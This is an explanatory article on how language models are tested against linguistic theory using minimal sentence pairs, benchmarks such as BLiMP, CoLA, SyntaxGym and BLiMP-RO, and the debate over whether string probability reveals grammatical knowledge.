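# Testing language models with linguistic theory: how grammar-based tests work, when they tell models apart, and what they assume

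## What does it mean to test a language model with grammar?

A grammar-based test of a language model takes sentences that linguists have already sorted into well-formed and ill-formed, and checks whether the model's probabilities separate them the same way. Most of these tests use pairs of sentences. For example, the tester takes *The keys to the cabinet are on the table*, changes *are* to *is*, and compares the probabilities that the model gives to the two versions. English requires *are* because the verb agrees with *keys*, not with the nearer noun *cabinet*. A model that regularly gives the higher probability to the correct version of such sentences has learned something about English agreement. Linguists and computer scientists still dispute how much it has learned and whether "knowing the grammar" is a good description of it.

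### What a language model computes

A language model is a system that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in that vocabulary. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and Meta's Llama 3 has 128,256. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (Jumelet, 2024) describes how a program generates text by using these probabilities to pick the next word, adding that word to the input, and repeating the step.

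Testing needs no writing. The tester supplies a finished sentence and reads off the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. The product of these numbers is the string probability, the probability of the whole sentence. A product of many small numbers soon becomes unmanageably tiny, so researchers add logarithms instead. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, use this sum:

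log P(w₁ … w_N) = log P(w₁) + log P(w₂ | w₁) + … + log P(w_N | w₁ … w_N₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". For example, using invented numbers, if a model gives *The* a probability of 0.05 at the start of a sentence, *dog* 0.002 after *The*, and *barks* 0.01 after *The dog*, the probability of the string *The dog barks* is 0.05 × 0.002 × 0.01, or one in a million. The natural logarithms of the three probabilities add up to −3.0 − 6.2 − 4.6, or about −13.8.

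Each extra token lowers the sum of log probabilities, so long sentences tend to score lower than short ones, whether or not they are grammatical. The model also gives some probability, however small, to every string, including strings that no English speaker would accept, so a tester cannot identify ungrammatical sentences by looking for probabilities of zero. Hu and colleagues consider it right for a practical system to give ungrammatical strings some probability, since people produce such text and a model has to handle it.

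The recipe works for models that read from left to right, such as GPT-2 and Llama. Google's BERT instead learned to fill a gap from the words on both sides of it. For models like BERT, Li (2022) describes a substitute in *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models*, which is to hide each token in turn, record its log probability, and add up the results. The total can rank sentences within one such model, but it is not comparable with the total from a left-to-right model.

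### Grammatical, acceptable, probable

Whether numbers like these have anything to do with grammar is a question older than the models. In *Syntactic Structures* (1957) the linguist Noam Chomsky set linguistics the task of separating the grammatical sequences of a language from the ungrammatical ones, and then asked what "grammatical" could mean. It could not mean "on record", because speakers constantly produce and understand sentences that nobody has used before. It could not mean "meaningful" either, and he showed this with two strings that became famous:

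(1) Colorless green ideas sleep furiously.

(2) Furiously sleep ideas green colorless.

Both strings are nonsense, but any English speaker recognises only (1) as a sentence. Speakers read (1) aloud with ordinary sentence intonation and (2) with a falling tone on every word, as if it were a list, and they remember (1) more easily. Chomsky used the same strings to argue against the idea that "grammatical" means "statistically likely". He reasoned that neither string, nor any part of either, had probably ever occurred in English conversation, so any statistical model would have to reject both on the same grounds. If one ranked all sequences of a given length by their statistical closeness to English, he wrote, grammatical and ungrammatical ones would be scattered throughout the list. He added in a footnote that some subtler relation between statistics and syntax was conceivable, though he knew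 of no proposal without obvious flaws.

Chomsky was wrong about the two strings. In 2000 the computer scientist Fernando Pereira fitted a simple statistical model to newspaper text, and under that model (1) was about 200,000 times more probable than (2). A model can learn from other sentences which sorts of word tend to follow which, even if *green ideas* never appears in its training text. Chomsky's prediction about the ranked list has held up much better. Hu and colleagues pooled grammatical and ungrammatical sentences from five English data sets, and no score they derived from GPT-2 or Llama-3-70B separated the two groups well, because a sentence's probability also depends on how likely anyone is to express that meaning. So a model may rank two versions of one sentence correctly even when its scores can't separate a mixed set of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

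In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Chomsky distinguished grammatical sentences from acceptable utterances, which are natural and immediately comprehensible. *The man whom the boy whom the teacher praised described has left* is grammatical but hardly acceptable. Under the rules of English, it means that the teacher praised the boy, the boy described the man, and the man has left. Most readers have trouble following it anyway, which Chomsky attributed to memory, because people struggle to keep track of one relative clause inside another.

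Chomsky treated grammaticality as part of competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, and acceptability as part of performance, the use of that language in actual situations, where memory limits, distraction and slips of the tongue interfere. Nobody can observe competence directly, so linguists infer it from what people say and how they judge sentences. Chomsky thought it unlikely that anyone would find an experimental procedure that could conclusively determine whether a sentence is grammatical.

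Similarly, someone testing a language model observes the string probabilities it produces and wants to know what regularities lie behind them. Grammaticality depends on the grammar a linguist has worked out, acceptability on speakers' reactions, and string probability on the model's calculations, so the three terms should be kept separate. Testers use string probability as evidence about a model's grasp of grammaticality, and often collect acceptability judgments to check the linguist's verdicts.

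### Scoring a minimal pair

Comparing the probabilities of unrelated grammatical and ungrammatical sentences is not a useful test of a model's grammar. In Li's example, *Those narwhals come from Tuktoyaktuk* is grammatical but contains rare words, so it may have a lower probability than the ungrammatical *The car are yellow*. Tests therefore usually compare minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect and match in everything else, so that the effects of length, vocabulary and subject matter more or less cancel.

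The sentence about the keys comes from Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*. They chose subject-verb agreement because it depends on sentence structure, not just word order. A program that makes each verb agree with the most recent noun gets most English sentences right, since the subject is usually next to its verb. It fails on *The keys to the cabinet* because the most recent noun is singular and the subject is plural. Psycholinguists call an intervening noun like *cabinet* an attractor. To choose the correct verb form despite the attractor, a model has to identify *keys* as the head of the subject or do something equivalent.

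Suppose, using invented numbers, that after *The keys to the cabinet* a model gives *are* a probability of 0.03 and *is* a probability of 0.006. Each word's probability depends only on the words before it, so the identical words before the verb have the same probabilities in both sentences and cancel when we take the ratio of the sentences' probabilities. The ratio at the verb is 0.03 to 0.006, or 5, and its natural logarithm is about 1.6. The words after the verb do not necessarily cancel, because they follow *are* in one sentence and *is* in the other.

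| Words | Probability after *are* is chosen | Probability after *is* is chosen | Difference in log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinet | same | same | 0 |
| are / is | 0.03 | 0.006 | +1.61 |
| on | 0.08 | 0.10 | −0.22 |
| the | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| table | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Whole sentence | | | +1.39 |

In this example, *on* is slightly more likely after *is*, which reduces the lead of the sentence with *are*. The total stays positive, and the sentence with *are* is four times as probable as the one with *is*, so the model passes.

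Some tests compare only the probabilities a model gives to the correct and incorrect forms of a verb, ignoring the rest of the sentence. *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (Marvin and Linzen, 2018) explains that this works only when the error lies in a single word and the words before it are enough to reveal it. For example, *ever* normally needs a negative word earlier in the sentence, so *No students have ever lived here* is grammatical and *Most students have ever lived here* is not. The two sentences differ in their first word, but a sentence can start with *Most*, and the error appears only at *ever*. Marvin and Linzen therefore compared the probabilities of complete sentences.

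Another choice is whether to adjust for sentence length. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad suite for comparing models, includes pairs such as *Craig explored that grocery store* and *Craig explored that grocery stores*, and counts the model correct if the grammatical sentence has the higher log probability per token. Dividing by the number of tokens can change which sentence scores higher, but only if the two sentences have different numbers of tokens. For example, a ten-token sentence with a log probability of −30 scores higher in total than an eleven-token sentence with −31, but lower per token (−3.0 against about −2.8).

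A model's score on a whole set of tests is the percentage of pairs it orders correctly, and guessing would score 50. Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, note that the tester does not have to train a classifier on top of the model, as earlier acceptability tests required. This removes the worry that the classifier has learned the distinction instead of the model. However, the score loses detail, because a correctly ordered pair counts the same whether the margin is small or large. Li reports that Niu and Penn objected to this kind of scoring in 2020 because ignoring the size of the differences hides the contrasts between models that the tests are meant to find.

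### Why testers turned back to linguistic theory

Li motivates tests drawn from syntax textbooks by describing problems with the many benchmarks that language technology already had by the early 2020s. SQuAD 2 tests question answering, and SuperGLUE tests several kinds of language understanding. Their designers meant them to be hard, but models exceeded the human score on both within months of release, when nobody considered either skill solved. Some of the gains came from shortcuts. In one data set, a model could guess that two sentences contradicted each other whenever it saw a negation word. Such shortcuts are hard to remove from data that crowdworkers annotate, especially when nobody can state exactly how the right answer follows from the input.

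Linguists have spent decades stating exactly which sentences of a language are well formed and how their structure affects their meaning. Testers can use that work to build items that differ only in the feature under study, so that a wrong answer points to a particular weakness, such as trouble with agreement over a long distance. Li does not propose replacing ordinary benchmarks with such tests. Someone choosing a system for question answering still needs a question-answering score. The linguistic tests are for people who want to understand the models they already have.

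Marvin and Linzen argued that perplexity, the standard measure of how well a language model predicts unseen text (lower is better), does not isolate a model's grasp of syntax. Perplexity reflects every kind of successful prediction, including common phrases and plausible topics. Most sentences are simple and most words are predictable from their neighbours, so a model can do well on perplexity with weak syntax. They pointed to a 2018 comparison by Tran and colleagues between an LSTM, a network that reads word by word and keeps a running memory, and a model that relied on attention, which lets each word draw directly on all the earlier ones. The attention model had slightly better perplexity but made three times as many errors on difficult cases of subject-verb agreement. This result would have been a misleading forecast, because attention-based models called Transformers later displaced LSTMs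 almost everywhere. But it still shows that perplexity and agreement can rank two models in opposite orders.

Work on agreement had started two years earlier, when Linzen and colleagues trained a small LSTM on about 1.35 million Wikipedia sentences to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural. It was wrong in 0.83% of cases overall and in 17.6% of cases with four attractors between subject and verb. An LSTM trained only to predict the next word did worse than chance on the hard cases, and Linzen and colleagues concluded that next-word prediction alone was too weak a signal for learning this kind of grammar. Results from later models have overturned that conclusion. Hu and colleagues report that GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B, both trained on plain text prediction, choose correctly in about 80% of pairs that cover a far wider range of grammar.

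Marvin and Linzen replaced naturally occurring sentences with about 350,000 constructed pairs, and tested reflexive pronouns and words like *ever* as well as agreement. In 2019 Warstadt, Singh and Bowman released CoLA, a collection of 10,657 sentences from linguistics publications, labeled with the original authors' acceptability judgments. A model first trains on CoLA as a classifier. Two broad test sets from 2020 need no such training. *BLiMP*, by Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, contains 67 sets of 1,000 English sentence pairs generated from linguists' templates. SyntaxGym, by Jennifer Hu and colleagues, covers 34 phenomena and often requires a model to satisfy several inequalities at once to earn a point.

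### Ranking models and explaining them

One use of these scores is to compare models. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, for example, includes BLiMP as one measure among many. Such comparisons depend on whether one model reliably outscores another, so a flaw in the test does little harm if it affects every model equally.

To decide whether a model knows a grammar as people do, a tester also needs correct verdicts from linguists, model scores that mean something comparable to a speaker's judgment, and a way to exclude other explanations for the model's answers. Jumelet observes that the strength of the evidence depends on which alternative explanations the tester has considered, and that this is ultimately a matter of judgment. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues, who ask whether language models can serve as models of how people acquire language, criticize BLiMP on these grounds, noting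 that its templates often produce sentences with little structural variety and implausible meanings.

If *cabinet* leads a model to choose the wrong verb form, the error lowers its score in a ranking, but a psycholinguist may take it as a hint that the model handles agreement somewhat as people do. People make agreement errors too, and attractors are a well-known cause. Marvin and Linzen saw no reason to treat human accuracy as a ceiling and were content to aim for 100%, but they also compared the models' mistakes with those of human participants, since similar errors may be a sign of similar representations.

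## How is a test built from linguistic theory?

Before scoring a model on sentence pairs, test designers have to decide which grammatical contrasts to test, how to group them, how much the two sentences may differ, and which one counts as correct. They use linguistic theory for all of these decisions, but they have made them in different ways. BLiMP is a good place to start because many later benchmarks borrow its method or its list of contrasts.

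### From one contrast to a thousand pairs

Linguists have no agreed list of core grammatical phenomena, so *BLiMP* started from syntax textbooks and took frequent appearance there as an informal sign that a phenomenon was core. It includes only contrasts that can be shown with two sentences of equal length that differ in at most one vocabulary item.

For each contrast, a linguist wrote a template for the order of phrases in the acceptable and unacceptable sentences. For example, a template for the rule about *ever* might have a subject, then an auxiliary verb, an adverb and a verb phrase. The adverb slot holds *ever* in the unacceptable sentence and an ordinary adverb such as *clearly* in the acceptable one. A script then fills the other slots from a vocabulary of more than 3,000 items, using the same words in both sentences. The builders had annotated each item with grammatical and semantic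 features, so the script can match a singular subject with *has* and give each verb the kind of object or clause it requires. One resulting pair is *The truck has clearly tipped over* and *The truck has ever tipped over*.

The script repeats this until it has 1,000 pairs, which make up one paradigm. The builders sorted their 67 paradigms into 12 phenomena. In this table, an asterisk marks the unacceptable version, as is usual in linguistics.

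| Phenomenon | Paradigms | Example | Reason for the contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anaphor agreement | 2 | Many girls insulted themselves / \*herself. | A reflexive pronoun matches its antecedent |
| Argument structure | 9 | Rose wasn't disturbing / \*boasting Mark. | *Boast* does not take a person as its object |
| Binding | 7 | Carlos said that Lori helped him / \*himself. | A reflexive needs an antecedent in its own clause |
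| Control and raising | 5 | There was bound / \*unable to be a fish escaping. | *Unable* needs a subject that could be unable, and *there* refers to nothing |
| Determiner-noun agreement | 8 | Rachelle had bought that chair / \*chairs. | *That* goes with a singular noun |
| Ellipsis | 2 | … one important book and Stacey cleans a few / \*… one book and Stacey cleans a few important. | Speakers can drop the noun after *a few*, but not after *a few important* |
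| Filler-gap dependencies | 7 | Brett knew what / \*that many waiters find. | *Find* needs an object, and only *what* supplies one |
| Irregular forms | 2 | Aaron broke / \*broken the unicycle. | A participle needs an auxiliary verb |
| Island effects | 8 | Which bikes is John fixing? / \*Which is John fixing bikes? | *Which* cannot move to the front without its noun |
| Negative polarity items | 7 | The truck has clearly / \*ever tipped over. | *Ever* needs negation or a similar context |
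| Quantifiers | 4 | No boy knew fewer than / \*at most six guys. | *At most* does not work under a negative word |
| Subject-verb agreement | 6 | These casseroles disgust / \*disgusts Kayla. | A plural subject takes a plural verb |

Each phenomenon counts toward the overall score in proportion to the number of paradigms that the builders wrote for it. The three kinds of agreement supply 16 paradigms, nearly a quarter of the total, while quantifiers supply four. An average for one phenomenon can also hide opposite results. In the original tests, the models mostly passed the filler-gap paradigms in which the unacceptable sentence lacked a required gap, but failed those in which it had a gap that it should not have, such as *Brett knew that many waiters find*. The builders concluded that success on one paradigm is not enough to credit a model with a grammatical concept.

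### What the main contrasts involve

Agreement is the simplest case, and the builders varied its difficulty across paradigms. Some paradigms use irregular plurals such as *men*, which lack the final *-s* that a model could otherwise use as a cue. Others put an attractor between the subject and the verb, as in *The sisters of Cheryl bake*.

Binding concerns which noun a pronoun can refer back to. In *Carlos said that Lori helped himself*, the reflexive *himself* must refer to a noun inside the clause *Lori helped himself*, where Lori is the only candidate. The sentence is therefore unacceptable only if Lori is a woman, and BLiMP's builders acknowledge that they relied on stereotyped links between names and genders. The rule for reflexives is the first of three binding principles that Chomsky set out in 1981. The other two restrict what ordinary pronouns and names can refer to. For example,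 *Carlos helped him* is fine unless *him* means Carlos. BLiMP covers only the first principle because a written sentence does not show whom the writer has in mind.

English questions usually put the question word at the front and leave a gap where the answer would go, as in *What did Bill buy?* An island is a part of a sentence that does not allow such a gap. Bill can buy potatoes and onions, but *What did Bill buy potatoes and?* is ungrammatical, even though its meaning would be clear. In the BLiMP example, *which* goes with *bikes* and cannot move to the front without it.

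A single pair of sentences is a weak test of islands. A model may give a sentence a low probability because its structure is complicated or because the question word is far from its gap, without having learned that the combination is forbidden. The BLiMP paper recommends a factorial design for a full assessment. This design crosses two factors, the presence of an island and the attempt to question something inside it, so that the tester can separate the effect of the combination from the effect of each factor alone.

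Linguists call words such as *ever* and *any* negative polarity items. Negation allows these words, and so do questions, as in *Has the truck ever tipped over?* When a negative word is what allows them, it also has to be in the right place. The truck pair does not test this, because neither of its sentences contains a negative word.

### Published examples with yes/no labels

In *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments*, Warstadt, Singh and Bowman (2018) built CoLA entirely from example sentences that linguists had already published in textbooks, articles and reference works, including John Ross's 1967 dissertation on islands and Beth Levin's 1993 survey of English verbs. Linguists construct such examples to support an argument, so an unacceptable one tends to be wrong for a single identifiable reason.

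CoLA labels a sentence unacceptable if its source marks it with an asterisk. Fewer than 3% of cases had a weaker mark in the source. The compilers dropped sentences marked "?" or "#" and counted those marked "??" or "\*?" as unacceptable. They split the compressed example *Betsy buttered (\*at) the toast* into an acceptable sentence without *at* and an unacceptable one with it.

They also used theory to decide what to leave out. They excluded sentences such as *Bill fell off the ladder in an hour*, which are odd only because of how the world works. They excluded *He loves John* as a way of saying that John loves himself, because the same words are fine if *he* is someone else. They left out made-up words such as *arrivable*, which many models of the time could not process. They also excluded violations of rules that people learn from teachers, such as the ban on ending a sentence with a preposition,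 because linguistic theory does not count these rules as part of a native speaker's grammatical knowledge. *QFrBLiMP* (2025), a benchmark for Quebec French, does include such violations, and takes its pairs from a government website that advises the public on correct and incorrect usage.

CoLA labels single sentences because most theories in generative grammar, the tradition that Chomsky began, divide sentences into grammatical and ungrammatical ones. Comparing two sentences does not test that division directly. However, CoLA needs an extra classifier, which a test on pairs does not.

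The mix of phenomena in CoLA reflects what linguists write about. More than 40% of the sentences in its development set involve unusual arrangements of a verb's subject and objects, such as passives. Warstadt and colleagues did not try to correct this because they doubted that anyone could define a balanced collection.

### Four versions of one sentence

SyntaxGym uses the factorial designs that psychologists use to study reading. Hu, Gauthier and colleagues (2020) assembled its 34 test suites, 33 of them from earlier studies, in *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*. A suite typically has 20 to 30 hand-written items, each in several versions called conditions. The tester compares the model's surprisal only at one chosen region of the sentence. Surprisal is the negative base-2 logarithm of a word's probability given the words before it. A word with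 a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and a less expected word has more.

One suite tests whether a model connects a question word with a missing subject. Here is one of its items, with invented surprisals. Every version of the item continues with *in front of the guests at the holiday party*.

| Condition | Sentence | Region compared | Surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | I know that our uncle grabbed the food … | our uncle | 9 |
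| B | \*I know who our uncle grabbed the food … | our uncle | 11 |
| C | \*I know that grabbed the food … | grabbed | 14 |
| D | I know who grabbed the food … | grabbed | 8 |

Sentence A has no gap and doesn't need one. In B, *who* has no role, because *grabbed* already has a subject, the uncle, and an object, the food. In C, *grabbed* has no subject, and in D, *who* is its subject. The model passes an item if *our uncle* is more surprising in B than in A and *grabbed* is more surprising in C than in D. Because both conditions must hold, random guessing passes 25% of items, compared with 50% for a minimal pair.

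Each comparison uses the same words in two contexts, so it does not matter whether *our uncle* is a common phrase. Requiring a model to pass both comparisons also detects one that assigns lower probability to everything after *who*, because it would pass the comparison of A and B but fail the comparison of C and D.

Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, object that none of these strings is ungrammatical at the point where the model is measured. *I know who our uncle* could continue with *invited*, and *I know that grabbed* could continue with *everyone's attention*, with *that* as a pronoun. They are right that perfect knowledge of English grammar would not rule out either string. The suite measures how strongly a model expects a gap after a question word, which is related to knowing the rule but not the same.

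Other suites test the placement of negation. *No managers that respected the guard have had any luck* is acceptable, but *The managers that respected no guard have had any luck* is not. In the second sentence, *no* comes before *any* but is inside the relative clause and does not apply to the main clause. To pass, a model has to give *any* a higher probability in the first sentence and satisfy two further inequalities involving versions with two negatives or none. A model that guessed would pass about 16% of these items.

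Some test suites contain no ungrammatical sentences. *The child kicked in the chaos found her way back home* is grammatical, but readers stumble at *found* because they have taken *kicked* as the main verb. Replacing *kicked* with *forgotten* removes the ambiguity and most of the difficulty. The tester checks whether the model's surprisal at *found* also falls. The expected result comes from research on how people read, so a model could know English grammar perfectly and still fail.

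Hu and colleagues grouped the suites into six "circuits" by the kind of processing they thought each requires. Reflexives and negative polarity items are both in the licensing circuit because both need an earlier word in a suitable structural position, whereas BLiMP puts them in separate categories. These groupings are guesses about which skills go together, and researchers can check them against a model's internal workings. In the small open model Pythia 1B, Kumon and Yanaka found that the same few components handled seven different filler-gap constructions. They found no shared mechanism for negative polarity items across eight contexts, so a single score for these items may average several separate abilities.

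Hu and colleagues also checked how much of an introductory syntax textbook their test suites covered, leaving out concepts that presuppose one particular analysis. The suites covered 16 of the remaining 47 phenomena, across 11 of 15 chapters.

### An Italian test for a theoretical dispute

BLiMP-IT has a more explicitly theoretical purpose. In *Language models assessment through linguistically motivated contrasts*, Bressan, Barbini and colleagues (2026) want it to provide evidence about the poverty of the stimulus, the argument that children hear too little to learn certain parts of grammar from experience alone and so must be born with some of that knowledge. If a model learned those parts from an amount of text comparable to what children hear, the argument would be weaker.

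This purpose influenced the choice of contrasts. The benchmark covers 78 phenomena in four groups: agreement and inflection, verb class and argument structure, pronouns, and non-local dependencies. The last group includes constructions that theorists often discuss, such as parasitic gaps. An English example is *Which report did you file without reading?*, where the gap after *reading* is possible only because of the gap after *file*. Many of the remaining items come from BLiMP, in translation, and from two Italian resources: COnVERSA, a set of minimal pairs for assessing grammatical knowledge, and AcCompl-it, a data set for an evaluation campaign on how acceptable and how complex sentences are. The project also compares models with children, and seven-year-olds reached about 86% accuracy.

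*BLiMP-IT*, a 2025 conference paper by Barbini, Piccini Bianchessi and colleagues, describes a way to generate further pairs automatically. The team began with about 2.4 million tokens of Italian child-directed speech, film subtitles, songs, telephone conversations and fairy tales. Software tagged each word with its part of speech, and the team marked by hand which nouns refer to living things, since this can affect grammaticality in Italian. They then wrote templates in pairs, one grammatical and one with a violation, and a program filled both with the same words. For example, *La ragazza mangia la mela* ("The girl eats the apple") becomes ungrammatical with the plural verb *mangiano*. If the program cannot find a suitable word, it tries another or skips the pair. At least two experts review each result.

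The method had produced 2,899 pairs for 18 of the 78 phenomena. Generating sentences automatically saves writing each one by hand, but writing the templates still takes a lot of linguistic expertise. The team sometimes had to go back to the theory of a construction to decide what a minimal violation of it would be.

A list of contrasts made for English also misses rules in other languages. *BLiMP-RO* (Popa, Feroiu and colleagues, 2026), a Romanian benchmark, adds rules that have no English counterpart. For example, *Nimeni nu a venit* ("Nobody came") literally means "nobody not has come", and Romanian requires both negatives. The benchmark also includes a few "preference" pairs, in which both sentences are grammatical but speakers should strongly prefer one, such as a sentence with and without an unnecessary subject pronoun. In these pairs, the label marks the more natural sentence rather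 than the only grammatical one.

### Templates, hand-written items and real sentences

With templates, a script can generate 1,000 sentence pairs as easily as ten, and the sentences in each pair differ only where the linguist intends. Some of these sentences are ones nobody would say, such as *Sam ran around some glaciers*. *BLiMP* argues that this does little harm, because the oddity is the same in both sentences and cancels out when they are compared.

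This defence works when the changed word has little to do with the oddity, as with *some glaciers*, but less well when the change affects the meaning. One BLiMP pair contrasts *James is pleasant to flee from*, labeled acceptable, with *James is apt to flee from*. The first follows the same pattern as *James is easy to talk to*, but it is hard to imagine when anyone would say it. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (Tang and Qu, 2026) reports that only half of the human judges chose the sentence labeled acceptable. The template was grammatically correct, but the randomly chosen words made the item a poor test.

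Hand-written items avoid most of these accidents, but there are few of them. Kumon and Yanaka point out that SyntaxGym has 20 to 40 items per pattern, which makes it insensitive to small improvements. If a model's true accuracy on some contrast is 80%, chance alone could easily move its score by 15 points in either direction on 25 independent items, compared with about 2.5 points on 1,000. Templates can supply that many items, but their advantage is smaller than these figures suggest. A thousand pairs from one template vary the words much more than the structure, so they measure a narrow ability precisely.

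Designers can also start from sentences people have written, which adds natural variety, but they then need a way to produce the unacceptable versions. Linzen and colleagues switched verbs in Wikipedia sentences between singular and plural. *BLiMP* considers this method too limited because it works only for agreement. The Romanian part of *MultiBLiMP*, which comes from grammatically annotated corpora, also covers only agreement. Other researchers translated sentences into another language and back, which produces many kinds of error but gives no control over which ones. A model may also prefer the original sentence because it saw it in training. The Russian benchmark *RuBLiMP* (2024) alters corpus sentences by rule and screens its test data to reduce overlap with training data.

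Recent benchmarks often combine hand-written sentence pairs with generated ones. The Dutch BLiMP-NL has ten hand-written pairs per paradigm and 90 that were generated semi-automatically and checked by people. For BLiMP-RO, Popa and colleagues wrote about ten pairs for each of 50 phenomena, then had Claude Opus 5.5, a language model, generate 120 more for each. Human annotators accepted 5,942 of the 6,000 generated pairs.

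In BLiMP-RO, pairs on the same phenomena were evidently easier or harder depending on whether a person or a language model wrote them. Two large multilingual models, EuroLLM and Salamandra, both scored 82% on the hand-written pairs, but 91% and 90% on the generated ones. Two models pretrained specifically on Romanian also did better on the generated pairs, by three or four points. Small models that Popa and colleagues trained from scratch on 10 million words of video captions did slightly worse on them. One possible explanation is that language models write sentences that other large models can easily predict, but Popa and colleagues did not test this.

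## Can a sentence's probability show whether a model knows its grammar?

A model passes a minimal pair by giving the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Critics object that a model could do this every time and still be unable to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

### The missing threshold

The dispute began in 2023, when Vittoria Dentella, Fritz Günther and Evelina Leivada asked three OpenAI models whether sentences were grammatical and got answers little better than guesses. Jennifer Hu and four colleagues responded in 2024 by instead comparing the probabilities of the sentences in minimal pairs, built partly from the same sentences, and reported near-perfect scores.

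Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, objected that this was a different and easier question, and a double standard for people and models. A sentence either breaks a rule or it doesn't, whatever sentence it is compared with. If probability reflects grammaticality, they argued, grammatical sentences should fall above some threshold and ungrammatical ones below it. The best possible threshold they found in Hu's data classified 60% of sentences correctly for one version of GPT-3 and 58% for another, when guessing would get about half right. They then tested 13 open models on two data sets, one of them BLiMP, and the best thresholds were right 55% to 61% of the time.

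The linguist Roni Katzir had made a broader claim in 2023, that the distinction between what is likely and what is grammatical is "entirely foreign" to these models. People can recognise an unlikely sentence as grammatical and a common mistake as a mistake, but in his view language models can only distinguish more likely from less likely. He asked ChatGPT whether *are* or *destroys* was the better next word after *The little duck that met the horses with the blue spots yesterday*. It chose *are*, which is a much more common word but does not agree with *duck*. This example doesn't tell us much about string probability, since Katzir asked one chatbot for a verbal judgement, but his general point still applies, because we cannot tell from a single number whether a sentence is rare or ungrammatical.

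Hu and colleagues gave a fuller answer in 2025. They point out that a threshold on raw string probability could not separate grammatical from ungrammatical strings even for a perfect model of English. The probabilities of all strings add up to no more than 1, so at most a million strings can each have a probability of one in a million or higher. English has infinitely many grammatical sentences, because a speaker can always add another clause. So for any ungrammatical string with a probability above zero, infinitely many grammatical sentences are less probable. But this argument relies on very long sentences, and test sentences are mostly short. To explain why the probabilities of short grammatical and ungrammatical strings also overlap, Hu and colleagues needed an account of where a string's probability comes from.

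### Messages and errors

Their account describes how text is produced. A writer has a message in mind and puts it into words, usually correctly but sometimes with an error. The probability of a string s is then

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

where the sum runs over every message m and over both values of g, which is 1 if the writer follows the grammar and 0 if not. P(m) is the probability that anyone wants to express the message. P(g | m) is the probability that they express it with or without an error, and P(s | m, g) is the probability that the result is exactly this string.

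A "message" here includes the choice of construction as well as the meaning. *Sam gave presents to the children* and *Sam gave the children presents* describe the same event but count as two messages. Hu and colleagues define it this way so that each message has exactly one grammatical wording and each grammatical string has exactly one message. A string is ungrammatical if it is not the correct wording of any message.

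Errors happen in steps, starting from the correct wording. At each step, a writer makes an error with a small probability ε, and there are K possible errors. Given the message, the probability of producing one particular string is about ε/K if it is one error away from the correct wording, and about (ε/K)² if it is two errors away. For example, if writers make an error 1% of the time and there are ten possible errors, each string one error away has a probability of about 0.001.

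Now take a grammatical sentence with the message m. Nearly all its probability comes from people expressing m correctly, which happens with probability (1 − ε) × P(m). It could also arise by accident when someone botches a different message, but Hu and colleagues assume that this adds very little. Since ε is small, 1 − ε is close to 1, and so

log P(good) ≈ log P(m)

The ungrammatical partner can only come from errors. Versions with two or more errors are rare enough to ignore, which leaves the messages whose correct wording is one error away from the ungrammatical string. If M₁ stands for all of these messages together, the string's probability is about (ε/K) × P(M₁). To compare this with the grammatical sentence, Hu and colleagues define

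A = P(M₁) / (K × P(m))

and the probability of the ungrammatical string becomes ε × A × P(m), or

log P(bad) ≈ log P(m) + log ε + log A

A measures how probable the messages around the ungrammatical string are, compared with the intended one. If m is the only message nearby, A is simply 1/K. Hu and colleagues treat A as constant across pairs. Subtracting one equation from the other removes the message:

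log P(good) − log P(bad) ≈ −(log ε + log A)

If ε is 0.01 and A is 0.1, the grammatical sentence is 1,000 times as probable as its partner, no matter how ordinary or strange its subject is.

The subtraction works only if both sentences come from the same intended message. Hu and colleagues call a pair meaning-matched if the ungrammatical string is very likely a failed attempt to express what the grammatical one does. They strictly define a minimal pair as a meaning-matched pair with a single error. *Cordelia went to the store herself* and *He went to the store herself* are not meaning-matched, because someone who wrote the second probably meant *She went to the store herself* or *He went to the store himself*. People are more likely to write either of those than a sentence about someone called Cordelia, and a model could give the ungrammatical sentence a higher probability for that reason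 alone.

### Perfect on pairs, poor on the pool

To see why a threshold fails, suppose, using invented numbers, that the message of *The dog is asleep* has a probability of 10⁻⁸, the message of *The walrus is bankrupt* has a probability of 10⁻¹², and an error makes a sentence 1,000 times less probable.

| Sentence | Probability of message | Cost of error | Probability of string |
|---|---|---|---|
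| The dog is asleep | 10⁻⁸ | none | 10⁻⁸ |
| \*The dog are asleep | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻¹¹ |
| The walrus is bankrupt | 10⁻¹² | none | 10⁻¹² |
| \*The walrus are bankrupt | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻³ | 10⁻¹⁵ |

The model orders both pairs correctly, so its pair accuracy is 100%. But the ungrammatical sentence about the dog is ten times as probable as the grammatical one about the walrus. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. There are four ways to choose one of each, and the grammatical sentence scores higher in three of them, so the AUC is 0.75. No threshold classifies more than three of the four sentences correctly.

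The overlap grows as the messages become more varied. Suppose the probabilities of a large set of messages form a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of six powers of ten, and an error still lowers a sentence's probability by three powers of ten. The AUC would then be about 0.64, even though the grammatical sentence in every pair would still be the more probable one. So we would expect the overlap that Leivada, Günther and Dentella found even from a model that had mastered English grammar, as well as from many models that hadn't.

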